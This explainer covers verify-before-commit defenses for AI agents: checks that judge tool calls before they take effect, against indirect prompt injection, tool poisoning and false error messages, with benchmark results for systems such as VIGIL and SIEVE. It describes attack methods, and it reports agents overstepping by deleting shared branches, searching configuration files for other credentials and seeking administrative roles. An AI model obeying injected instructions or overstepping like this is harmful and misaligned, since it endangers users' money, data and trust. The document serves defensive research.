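# Verifying AI agents' actions before they take effect

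## What is verify-before-commit?

Verify-before-commit is a way of building AI agents in which something other than the agent judges a proposed action before it takes effect. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop, for example to read mail, edit files, send messages or move money. Commit is the moment when an action takes effect outside the agent's workspace, such as when a bank receives a transfer order. A bad decision caught before commit wastes only a little computing time, whereas after commit someone has to notice the mistake and repair it, which is not always possible.

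The name comes from Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, but the practice extends beyond that research system. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user to approve each command or file change. Since August 2026, an automated check has handled most of these approvals by default for subscribers on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

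### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

An agent works in steps. At each step the model receives the user's request together with a record of everything that has happened so far, and proposes a tool call: one concrete action, made of a tool's name and its arguments. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, write the action as a pair, a = (τ, θ), where τ is the tool and θ gives a value to each of its parameters, such as the recipient and the amount of a payment. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, o, to the record. Before step t the agent therefore works from the history

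Hₜ = (q, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)),

where q is the user's request.

Only q comes from the user. Any of the results may contain text that a stranger wrote, and the model receives q and the results as one long text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material that the agent will read, to redirect its actions. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated such attacks on working products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, and listed data theft among the consequences.

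Web pages and emails are the obvious carriers, but there are others. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six: retrieved documents, tool results, tool descriptions, the agent's stored memory, installed "skills" (packaged instructions for a type of task) and messages from other agents.

### A bill with two payees

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The agent opens the bill and finds the real payee's account number and the amount due. But an attacker has added a line requesting an additional "service fee", payable to a different account. The agent now proposes two payments. Liang and colleagues, who take this case from Weng and colleagues, chose it because the two payments are so alike. Both use the same payment tool, which the user has permitted, both come after the agent has read the bill, and both take their account number from it.

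Simple checks do badly here. One kind of filter works out from the user's request which tools the agent will need and blocks all others. Weng and colleagues show such a filter letting an attacker's payment through because the user had asked the agent to make a payment. A stricter rule would check provenance, the record of where a value used in an action came from, and refuse any account number taken from outside text. That would block the attacker's fee, but it would also block the bill the user wanted to pay, because the user never supplied an account number.

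How hard an action is to verify depends on the request. If a user writes "send $500 to this account", a checker can compare the proposed payment with the user's own words. But if the user writes "pay my latest electricity bill", the agent has to get the amount and the payee from what it reads. Weng and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. The user could specify both details, but would have to read the bill first and so do most of the job.

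### Who proposes, who judges, who executes

The pattern separates three roles. The agent proposes a tool call, a checker judges it, and an enforcer carries it out if the checker approves. A checker can be ordinary code, another model or a person, but only a model or a person is called a reviewer. In the bill example, the agent would propose two payment calls, the checker would return a verdict on each, and the enforcer, the only one of the three with the bank credentials, would send the approved calls.

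In the system Liang and colleagues built, the agent returns an action and a justification for it, and the checks run before the program executes the call. The checker can allow the action, block it, or ask the user. When it blocks an action, it also sends the agent a hint about how to get back to the task. Similarly, in Claude Code, the agent tries to find another approach after a block, and the product goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

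The checker's verdict has no effect without the enforcer. An agent with an unrestricted command line and access to a file containing the bank password can pay the attacker without calling the payment tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a precaution against this kind of gap. Many users had set standing rules that let the agent run any shell command or script without asking. Claude Code suspends those rules while the automated check is on, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the check.

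A checker usually needs few permissions. In read-only validation, it can inspect the proposed action and the current state, such as earlier payments to the same company, but cannot change anything. If an attacker deceives it, the damage is limited to a wrong verdict.

### Hijacking, honest mistakes and excess initiative

The service fee is a case of hijacking, but an agent can also do harm without an attacker. It might make a mistake, such as paying last year's bill, or paying the right bill twice because the first confirmation was slow to arrive. It might also go beyond the request by paying another unpaid bill after finding a reminder for it in the same folder, which the user may not want.

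Anthropic calls this last kind of behavior overeager and gives examples from its own incident log. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a code base, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. In a later case that Anthropic reports, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data sought a role with full administrative control. This behavior is hard to spot because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far. Anthropic also names a fourth possibility, a model that pursues a goal of its own. It wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, although it tests every released model for it.

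Blocking the action works against all of these, but recognizing which action to block takes different evidence in each case. For a suspected hijack, the checker has to determine where the instruction came from. For a mistake, it has to determine whether the agent's beliefs are true, such as whether a bill is still unpaid or a database is a test copy. For excess initiative, it has to determine what the user authorized, which a vague request can leave unclear even to a careful human reader. A checker that does well on one of these problems may therefore do poorly on another. Anthropic tuned its own checker mainly to mistakes and overeager behavior, for which it had real examples.

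The software developer Simon Willison likewise treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and worries more about injection. He has good reason to, because attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt to a better defense. They can study the checker and mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defense.

### Reading is not always harmless

Checking takes time and money, so most systems check only some actions. They usually check state-changing actions and skip read-only ones, which leave the outside world as it was. Weng and colleagues audit only state-changing actions before release. Liang and colleagues give each tool a fixed risk score from 0 to 1: 0.1 for reading a file, 0.5 for sending an email, 0.9 for deleting a file and 1.0 for transferring money. The score counts towards the verdict when code alone cannot settle the case. Claude Code skips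 the model-based check for reading and searching files.

Reading from the web can leak data. To fetch a page, the agent sends a request to someone else's server, and the address in that request can contain anything the agent knows. If an injected instruction leads the agent to fetch an address containing the user's password, the server receives the password, even though no file has changed and no money has moved. Anthropic's tests for data theft included credentials embedded in web addresses, and its product sends web fetches to the checker but lets local file reads through without that check. Liang and colleagues score a web search at 0.1, the same as reading a local file, which looks too low because the search terms also leave the machine.

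Even a purely local read can cause harm later, because any document the agent opens may contain an injection that enters the history and influences a later payment.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists the unauthorized release of information and its unauthorized modification as separate kinds of violation. A check that covers only state-changing actions guards against unauthorized modification but leaves many unauthorized releases unchecked.

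### Older ideas behind the pattern

The idea of placing a check between a program and the resources it can use dates from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be hostile and able to run any program. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) set out the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user is allowed to do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, the system always had to invoke it, and it had to be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson faulted one operating system of the day on size alone, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A language model used as the checker falls much further short of this standard, because nobody can test it on every text it might receive.

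Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the requirement that the guard always be in the path into the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They also advised skepticism towards systems that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check. The "don't ask again" button in agent products is such a shortcut. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that turns permission prompts off.

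These mechanisms decide who may do what, which is not enough for the bill. The user may pay anyone, and the agent acts with the user's authority, so a reference monitor with a perfectly accurate list of permissions would still allow the service fee.

Separation of duty comes closer. In bookkeeping, a clerk who prepares a payment voucher may not also issue the check for it. David Clark and David Wilson brought the rule into computer security in 1987, arguing that the field had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected the integrity of commercial records. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from NIST, the US standards agency, lists the parts of their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related principle, a lock with two keys held by different people, so that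 "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. An agent and its checker provide this protection only if text that deceives one does not also deceive the other.

The word "commit" comes from databases. A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect at the commit or none do. Database designers classify actions by how they can be reversed. Work on a temporary file needs no reversal, and a change to a stored record can be reversed if the system keeps a log. A "real" action is one that nobody can undo. Lecture slides on *The Transaction Concept* give the rule of deferring real actions until commit. Staging applies that rule to agents by holding back an action's effects until a checker approves them. A database commits once the transaction has run correctly, whereas verify-before-commit also requires a judgement on whether the action, such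 as a payment, is a good idea.

### How researchers measure a check

Some measures count whole runs of a task. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Clean utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack.

Papers differ on that last measure. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects, and Lin and colleagues are equally strict. The documentation of the UK government's version of *AgentDojo* asks only whether the agent solved the user's task while injections were present. For the bill, the two readings part ways when the agent pays both accounts:

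| Whom the agent pays | Attack succeeds? | Utility under attack, strict | Utility under attack, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real payee only | No | Counts | Counts |
| Both | Yes | Does not count | Counts |
| Attacker only | Yes | Does not count | Does not count |
| Nobody | No | Does not count | Does not count |

The bottom row shows why a low attack success rate proves little by itself, since an agent that never pays anyone is perfectly secure. Something close to this happens in practice. When Liang and colleagues compared several defenses, the one with the lowest attack success rate, 2.8%, completed only 42.5% of the clean tasks, while the undefended agent completed all of them.

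Other measures count single actions and describe the checker alone. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Neither translates directly into results for whole runs. Suppose an injection sways the agent in 30% of attacked runs, each attack needs one action, and the checker misses 10% of those actions. The attack success rate is then about 3%, but the agent itself resists 70% of the attacks and the checker stops 27%. False blocks add up over a task, so a checker that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions will interrupt about two in five tasks of fifty actions each, if its errors are independent.

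Many of the published figures on prompt injection come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks, set in simulated versions of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each user task is paired with each attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulation, such as whether money moved and to whom. The designers avoided using a language model as the grader because a successful injection might hijack it too. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so percentages from different years do not always refer to the same test.

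Attack success rates also depend heavily on how the injection is worded. Liang and colleagues tested one undefended agent on AgentDojo with four standard injection wordings. One succeeded in 41.3% of cases and the other three in fewer than 3% each, for an average of 12.0%.

Weng and colleagues make the more basic objection that AgentDojo's user requests already specify the action and that its injected text ignores the surrounding context. This is a little too sweeping, since one banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. But one of the attacker's goals in the banking tasks is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which is much easier to distinguish from a utility bill than a modest service fee would be. Weng and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentLure, has 320 attacked cases in which the request leaves details open and the injected text fits the document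 around it. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 28.8% of them.

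## How does a verify-before-commit agent work?

VIGIL, the research system that introduced the name verify-before-commit, is a good worked example because its builders described every part and measured what most parts contribute. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Science and Technology of China, released it in January 2026 and published it in July at ACL, a major conference on language processing. VIGIL mainly defends against injections that come from the tools themselves, whereas the attacker's text in the bill with two payees sat in a document.

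### Instructions hidden in tools

The software around a model shows it a description of each tool so that it knows what the tool does. The tool's supplier writes that description, and the supplier's code produces the results of each call, including error messages. Lin and colleagues call these descriptions and results the tool stream, as opposed to the data stream of emails, web pages and files. A malicious supplier controls the tool stream, and a model has some reason to follow instructions in it, because legitimate descriptions sometimes require one tool to run before another and legitimate error messages often include advice on what to try next.

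In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They ran 45 attacks, mostly through tool descriptions, on 18 models and 12 software frameworks for building agents. The tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents outside tools. The overall success rate was 22.9%, and rates ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. No framework inspected the descriptions before passing them to the model. A simple scanner for suspicious text patterns rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and 7.2% of a set of harmless descriptions.

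Lin and colleagues argue that stronger models are more vulnerable because training has made them better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The evidence is mixed. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral's newer large model and 21.6% against its predecessor, which supports the argument. But Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, with attacks succeeding 1.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 14.5% against Sonnet 4.5. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call, which is a reason to use an outside check.

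Models may be especially likely to obey instructions that appear in error messages. In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) placed the same instructions in ordinary tool results and in an error message, and tested four recent models. Average compliance was 16.7% for the ordinary results and 50% for the error message. This is thin evidence for a general rule, because the 50% comes from two of the four models obeying a single message, and a third model obeyed the ordinary results more often than the error. But when the researchers varied the error message, every model obeyed at least one version.

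Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything can stop injected text from adding steps, but the agent then cannot work around a tool that fails or returns a false error. Lin and colleagues tested CaMeL, which writes its whole plan in advance, on 150 cases with false error messages. No attack succeeded, but with the model Qwen3-max the agent completed only 2% of the users' tasks. Fixed plans also often fail when the agent has to read something to find out what the task is. In the tests for *Trident* (2026), a later defense, CaMeL completed 7% to 9% of such tasks without any attack.

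### From request to approved action

Instead of committing the agent's first choice of action, VIGIL generates several candidate paths, each a sequence of one or more actions, and commits only to a path that passes a check:

p* = select({p ∈ H : V(p, C, q) = true})

As before, q is the user's request. H is the set of candidate paths, and C is a set of constraints. V is the check, which returns true or false for each path, and "select" picks one of the paths that pass. Five parts carry this out. Lin and colleagues illustrate them with a user who wants help planning a trip.

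The first part, the intent anchor, is a language model that reads only the user's request and produces a rough plan and the constraints C. For the trip, it derives two constraints: the agent must stay within the travel domain, and any payment must go to a merchant. Each step of the plan also lists which kinds of operation it allows and forbids, such as searching, deleting or moving money. The final step, reporting back to the user, allows no tool calls. Since no outside text enters at this stage, an attacker cannot loosen the constraints.

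A second model, the perception sanitizer, then rewrites the tool text in neutral terms. It keeps the statement of what a tool does and the list of its parameters, and deletes orders, urgent language, warnings and suggested values. If a travel tool's description contained an order to run another tool first, the sanitizer would keep only the statement of the tool's purpose. It also deletes text in unclear cases. Some legitimate tools require a login or another call first, and the printed rules would delete that information too.

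The speculative reasoner uses the cleaned text to propose candidate paths, but no action takes effect yet. For the trip, it proposes two paths, one through a tool called Authorize_Transfer and one through Expedia_Search. If several tools could perform the current step, the reasoner must return all of them without choosing one. It also labels each action with the type of operation and the source of its inputs.

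The grounding verifier, another language model, is the checker in this design. It applies two tests, and a path must pass both:

V(p, C, q) = V_compliance(M, C) ∧ V_entailment(p, q)

M stands for the labels on the path's actions. The compliance test compares these labels with the constraints. It rejects the Authorize_Transfer path because that tool would send money to a person, and C permits payments only to merchants. The entailment test checks whether a path is a necessary step towards what the user requested. It is meant to catch actions that break no rule but that nobody asked for. For example, buying travel insurance from a genuine insurer could satisfy both constraints but fail the entailment test. Expedia_Search passes both tests.

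If several paths pass, the verifier selects the one that does no more than the step requires. It chooses simple tools over those that bundle several operations. If no path passes, the agent goes back and looks for another.

The fifth part is a memory of approved paths. After the Expedia_Search path passes, VIGIL stores it so that similar requests need less checking later, though a wrong approval would also stay in memory. Lin and colleagues ran 100 tasks in a row, once with 496 tools and once with 3,074. The larger set took more checking at first, but the effort per task soon leveled off in both runs.

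### The SIREN benchmark

Earlier benchmarks mostly assumed that tools were not malicious, so Lin and colleagues built their own, SIREN, on top of AgentDojo. Many of its 496 tools do similar things, so the agent has to tell genuine tools from malicious imitations. SIREN also includes random tool failures, because an agent would have no reason to act on a fake failure if real ones never occurred. It has 959 tool-stream cases of five kinds and 949 data-stream cases from AgentDojo. The researchers ran the tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-max and Google's Gemini-2.5-pro.

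The table gives the attack success rate on the tool-stream cases, first without a defense and then with VIGIL.

| What the attacker plants | Cases | Qwen3-max | Gemini-2.5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in a tool description | 174 | 88.5% → 16.1% | 64.9% → 23.0% |
| False dependencies between tools | 184 | 71.2% → 1.1% | 69.6% → 1.6% |
| Attractive features in a tool description | 179 | 65.4% → 24.0% | 54.2% → 38.0% |
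| Orders in a tool's result | 272 | 75.4% → 0.0% | 56.6% → 0.0% |
| Orders in an error message | 150 | 67.3% → 3.3% | 48.7% → 2.7% |
| All | 959 | 73.8% → 8.1% | 58.9% → 12.0% |

VIGIL stops nearly all attacks that arrive while the agent is running. Most of those that get through come from tool descriptions, especially for tools that only sound useful, which account for 43 of the 78 attacks that still succeed with Qwen3-max. This is expected from the design, since an attractive description contains no order for the sanitizer to delete, and the tool looks necessary because it appears to do what the user wants.

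### Safer, but often unhelpful

Lin and colleagues compared VIGIL with seven alternatives, including the undefended agent. The next table shows five of them, with figures for Qwen3-max before the slash and Gemini-2.5-pro after it. Tool-Filter permits only tools that the request seems to need. MELON looks for suspicious tool calls by rerunning the agent with parts of its input masked, and DRIFT updates its security rules as the agent works.

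| Defense | Tool-stream attack success (%) | Tool-stream utility under attack (%) | Data-stream attack success (%) | Data-stream utility under attack (%) | Clean utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 / 58.9 | 16.0 / 12.9 | 38.9 / 16.7 | 39.5 / 30.6 | 79.6 / 65.3 |
| Tool-Filter | 20.1 / 18.6 | 5.1 / 7.2 | 0.1 / 2.3 | 7.5 / 6.5 | 45.9 / 49.0 |
| CaMeL | 25.3 / 27.8 | 11.7 / 10.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.9 / 26.6 | 46.8 / 30.8 |
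| MELON | 36.7 / 32.6 | 19.5 / 13.9 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 35.6 / 24.7 | 71.4 / 43.9 |
| DRIFT | 32.6 / 33.1 | 14.6 / 15.9 | 14.1 / 10.2 | 59.8 / 47.6 | 76.5 / 55.1 |
| VIGIL | 8.1 / 12.0 | 27.5 / 18.5 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 40.6 / 39.3 | 74.5 / 40.8 |

With both models, VIGIL has the lowest attack success rate and the highest utility under attack on the tool stream, but most tasks still fail. The strict measure of utility excludes any run in which the attack succeeds, so in each run either the user's task succeeds, the attack succeeds, or neither does. With Qwen3-max, neither succeeds in 10% of tool-stream cases without a defense and 64% with VIGIL, which means that when VIGIL prevents an attack, the user's task usually still fails.

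False error messages were a major reason for building VIGIL, but its gain in utility is especially small against them. With VIGIL, a Qwen3-max agent completes 14.7% of the tasks where the attack comes in an error message, compared with 13.3% without a defense. It resists the false instructions but seldom finds another way to finish the task.

How much VIGIL lowers utility when there is no attack depends heavily on the model. Clean utility falls from 79.6% to 74.5% with Qwen3-max, but from 65.3% to 40.8% with Gemini-2.5-pro. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to a cautious verifier. With Gemini-2.5-pro, VIGIL scores well above CaMeL but below Tool-Filter, which reaches 49.0%. Lin and colleagues class both as isolation methods, yet say that VIGIL beats strict isolation methods by a wide margin.

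Two claims in the paper's abstract also hold better for Qwen3-max than for Gemini-2.5-pro. The first is that VIGIL lowers attack success by over 22% compared with dynamic defenses, which adjust while the agent runs. Its lead over DRIFT is 24.5 percentage points with Qwen3-max and 21.1 with Gemini-2.5-pro. The second is that VIGIL more than doubles the utility under attack of fixed-plan and fixed-permission defenses. With Qwen3-max, this utility is more than twice CaMeL's, but with Gemini-2.5-pro it is only 1.7 times CaMeL's.

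On the data stream, DRIFT is more useful than VIGIL but much less secure. With Qwen3-max, DRIFT completes 59.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 40.6% for VIGIL, but 14.1% of attacks succeed against it, compared with 0.3% against VIGIL. DRIFT might be the better choice for an agent that drafts documents for someone to read, but letting one attack in seven succeed is hard to accept for an agent that moves money.

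### Which parts do the work

Lin and colleagues also switched off four of the five parts, one at a time. The figures are for Qwen3-max.

| Version | Tool-stream attack success | Tool-stream utility under attack | Data-stream attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.1% | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Without constraints from the request | 15.3% | 21.6% | 3.2% |
| Without neutral rewriting | 24.2% | 18.6% | 12.3% |
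| Without multiple paths | 8.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Without the verifier | 45.1% | 13.8% | 7.0% |

The verifier matters most for security on the tool stream. Comparing runs with and without it suggests that it stops about four in five of the attacks that the other parts would let through. On the data stream, the sanitizer matters more, since attack success rises further without it than without the verifier. So part of VIGIL's protection comes from rewriting what the agent reads, before there is any action to verify.

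Having several paths barely improves security but triples utility under attack. With a single path, the agent completes 9.1% of tasks, fewer than the 16.0% it completes with no defense. If the checker can only reject proposals, the agent gets stuck whenever its first one is bad.

Patel and Pai saw something similar in two products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Neither coding agent obeyed the false error messages that had worked on the underlying models. The researchers credit the products' safeguards and the agents' own search tools, which the agents used when the malicious search tool reported an error.

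### Reasons for caution

The verifier depends on other language models. In the travel example, the compliance test works because the speculative reasoner has labeled Authorize_Transfer as a payment to a person. The reasoner bases that label on a tool description that the attacker may have written and the sanitizer has only trimmed. A malicious tool with a plausible description as a merchant checkout might get the wrong label and pass. The reasoner's printed instructions also include only one label for moving money, which is too coarse to distinguish a payment to a person from a merchant checkout, as the example requires.

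The bill with two payees would be harder still. A request to pay the latest electricity bill justifies a constraint such as "payments for electricity only", and a service fee on that bill arguably satisfies it. Whether the fee is necessary depends on whether the bill's text is true, which neither test establishes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed constraints may not suit open-ended tasks whose goals depend on what the agent reads. Their data-stream results provide little evidence about such tasks, because only about a fifth of AgentDojo's user tasks are open-ended in this way, according to a count cited in *Trident*.

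Some models can also now easily resist AgentDojo's standard attacks. In the *Trident* tests, an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in 909 runs. VIGIL's 0.3% on these cases is a large improvement for Qwen3-max, but a newer model might resist the same attacks without VIGIL.

SIREN is a harder test, but the team that designed the defense also wrote the attacks. The sanitizer has a list of wording to delete, and the verifier has a list of words to treat as suspicious in tool names. Several items on these lists appear in SIREN's attacks. An attacker who knew the lists could avoid them.

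The January version does not test an attacker of that kind. It uses a fixed set of attacks and assumes the attacker cannot see the model's internal state. Raising the ratio of malicious to benign tools to eight to one did not make many more attacks succeed, but this tests the number of attacks, not whether they adapt to the defense. The abstract that Lin and colleagues published at ACL repeats the main results and mentions no adaptive test.

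There also seem to be no independent replications. Patel and Pai discuss VIGIL without running it, as do Ahmed and Abbas (2026) in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*. VIGIL's code is public, so others could repeat the tests. Ahmed and Abbas's audit of their own earlier experiment on tool-description attacks gives a good reason to do so. The grading program in that experiment took account of which runs were meant to be attacks, so the same behavior could count as harmless in one run and as a successful attack in another. When Ahmed and Abbas regraded the runs on behavior alone, 58 apparent attacks turned out to be agents doing what the user had authorized, and only four cases of unauthorized behavior remained.

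## How can a checker recognize a hijacked action?

VIGIL's two tests do not distinguish between the two payments in the example of the bill with two payees, so a checker needs other evidence. Researchers have tried comparing the action with a plan written before the agent reads anything, checking where each value came from, rerunning the agent on altered input, and tracing the action back to the passage that prompted it.

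### AgentLure: attacks that fit the task

Many of the results below come from AgentLure, a benchmark Weng and colleagues built for cases like the bill. It has ten tasks in each of four settings: banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each task comes with eight attacks, for a total of 320 cases. Some attacks target the choice of tool or an argument passed to it, as in the bill. Others supply a false condition, a biased reason for choosing one option, or an extra step in a workflow. The remaining three arrive through the agent's memory, an installed skill or a message from another agent. Four frequent users of agents were paid to write the cases, and two of the researchers checked them and sent 23 back for redesign.

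Labeling outside text as untrusted does not help here. When the researchers wrapped outside text in special markers, attack success with GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, rose from 28.8% to 34.7%. When they told the agent not to follow instructions in that text, attack success was 33.1%. The injected text looks like evidence about the task, so an agent that ignores instructions in outside text may still act on it.

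AgentLure has only 40 tasks without attacks, so a single task moves clean utility by 2.5 percentage points.

### Comparing the action with a plan

The defense that Gong and Deng (2026) describe in *PlanGuard* uses a separate planner, a language model that receives only the user's request and the tool definitions. The planner returns a reference set R of expected actions, each with a tool and its arguments. No outside text reaches the planner, so an injection cannot alter R. When the agent proposes an action (τ, θ), one of three rules applies:

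- If R contains exactly this action, it passes.
- If no action in R uses the tool τ, code blocks the proposal.
- If R contains τ with different arguments, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless.

The third rule allows for trivial differences. The planner might write a date as "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek", and a strict comparison would block the call.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent and for both parts of the defense. To make hijacking easier, they instructed the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's result. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. Code alone also stopped every attack, but its false-block rate was 27.00% in the direct-harm part of the benchmark and 38.01% in the data-theft part. Adding the second model cut those rates to 0.97% and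 3.28%.

InjecAgent is a favorable test for this method because it has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so a hijacked agent will usually call a tool that the request gives it no reason to use. In the bill example, both payments use a tool in R, and neither matches exactly because the planner does not know the account number or the amount, so the second model has to judge both. It receives the request, the plan, the proposed call and the agent's reasoning, but not the bill, so it cannot look up which account belongs to the electricity company. The agent's reasoning might contain a clue, but the agent wrote it after reading the injected line. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limit with almost the same example, a request to pay a bill in an email.

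The defense IPIGuard also plans before the agent reads anything. Its plan is a graph showing which tool calls depend on which others, and the agent may add calls that only read data. In the AgentLure comparison by Liang and colleagues, IPIGuard had the lowest attack success rate but a clean utility of only 42.5%.

On AgentDojo, the same defense made an agent more useful. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that IPIGuard raised the clean utility of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 57.61% to 73.91%. The undefended agent often stopped to ask the user for the current time, and a fixed order of calls kept it working. A plan can help when requests specify the action in advance, as most of AgentDojo's do, but it can get in the way when they leave the action open, as AgentLure's do by design.

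DRIFT, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), lets the plan change. Its planner writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, along with a checklist for each tool's parameters. If the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT classifies the new call as read, write or execute. It allows reads, but for write and execute calls, a model judges whether the call serves the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user, which counts as a refusal in the tests. Another component deletes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the user's request, before they enter the agent's memory.

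With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, DRIFT lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to 1.4%. Weng and colleagues tested DRIFT with the same model on AgentLure and measured a rate of 8.1%. The checklist can require the account number to come from the bill, but the genuine number and the attacker's both do.

### Checking where each value came from

SIEVE, the system by Liang and colleagues, also starts with a plan, but its plan records where every argument should come from. Code checks what it can against that record, and a model judges the rest.

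Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request and the tool definitions into an Intent Graph:

G = (V, E, Ψ)

V is the set of expected tool calls, and E records which calls must come before others. For each parameter p of a call v, Ψ(v, p) gives the source of p's value in one of three forms, which Liang and colleagues call bindings.

| Binding | Where the value must come from | Example |
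|---|---|---|
| Literal(c) | The user's request, which contains the value c | The user asks to send $50, so the amount is Literal(50) |
| Field(u, k) | Field k in the result of an earlier call u | The "recipient" field of a structured record |
| Output(u) | Somewhere in the result of an earlier call u | An account number in the text of a bill |

The third form covers values that the planner cannot locate in advance. Suppose the user wants to change a scheduled rent payment. The tool returns a list of all scheduled payments, and the rent payment could be anywhere in it. The planner's instructions forbid it to guess a position, so it has to use Output.

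When the agent proposes a call, code looks for an expected call that uses the same tool, has not yet happened, and has all its predecessors complete. The result is one of three outcomes:

- **Pass:** exactly one expected call matches, and every argument equals the value that its binding gives.
- **Deviation:** no expected call matches, or an argument differs from a known expected value.
- **Unresolved:** several expected calls match, or code cannot work out an expected value. An Output binding always leads here.

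A call that passes runs immediately. Deviations and unresolved calls go to a model, so code never blocks a call by itself. This is more lenient than PlanGuard, which blocks any tool missing from the plan.

For the bill, the graph would contain one call that reads the file and one that makes a payment, with Output bindings for the account and the amount. If the agent proposes the real payment first, that call is unresolved. Once it has gone through, no expected payment remains, so the service fee is a deviation. If the agent proposes the fee first, the fee is unresolved instead. Either way, both calls can reach the model. Code could approve the real payment without the model if the bill were a structured record with a payee field that the attacker could not change.

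For each call that code cannot settle, SIEVE computes a score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.1 S_sem + 0.7 S_causal + 0.1 S_prov + 0.1 (1 − S_risk)

- S_sem measures how similar in meaning the user's request is to the agent's justification for the call. A small model computes it by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.
- S_causal is the reviewing model's rating of whether the task needs this call, given the request and the history.
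- S_prov rates the reliability of the source. A deployed system could update it from past verdicts, but the tests used fixed values.
- S_risk is the tool's fixed risk score, which is 1.0 for sending money.

SIEVE approves the call if S is at least 0.8 and blocks it if S is 0.5 or less. In between, it asks the user.

The decision depends mostly on S_causal, the reviewing model's rating. The other three terms add up to at most 0.3, so SIEVE cannot approve a call if S_causal is below about 0.71 or block one if S_causal is 1. Payments need a higher S_causal for approval because their risk term adds nothing. Suppose both payments in the example have an S_sem of 0.8 and an S_prov of 0.5, which together add 0.13 to the score. If the model rates the real payment 1.0, the score is 0.83 and SIEVE approves it. If the rating is 0.9, the score is 0.76 and SIEVE asks the user. If the model rates the service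 fee 0.5, the score is 0.48 and SIEVE blocks it.

The two payments come from the same source, so provenance does little to distinguish them at this stage. The decision depends on whether the model considers the fee necessary. Its instructions allow outside content to supply facts but not to authorize new goals. When Liang and colleagues removed S_causal in an AgentDojo test with the model Kimi K2, attack success rose from 0.53% to 4.95% and utility under attack fell from 82.51% to 66.49%.

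On AgentLure with DeepSeek V4 Pro, SIEVE lowered the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%, or 19 of the 320 attacks. When there was no attack, the agent with SIEVE completed all but one task (97.5%), while the undefended agent completed them all. No attack on the choice of tool, an argument or a condition succeeded. Most of the successful attacks came through handoffs, skills and workflows that the agent was supposed to follow.

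On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, attacks against the defended agent succeeded 0.34% of the time on average across four injection wordings. Its utility without attacks was 87.63%, compared with 89.69% for the undefended agent. Nearly all of the improvement in attack success came from the one wording that worked well against the undefended agent. With the defense, that wording's success rate fell from 41.31% to 0.84%.

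The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini on AgentLure, attack success fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, but utility under attack fell too, from 31.9% to 20.6%.

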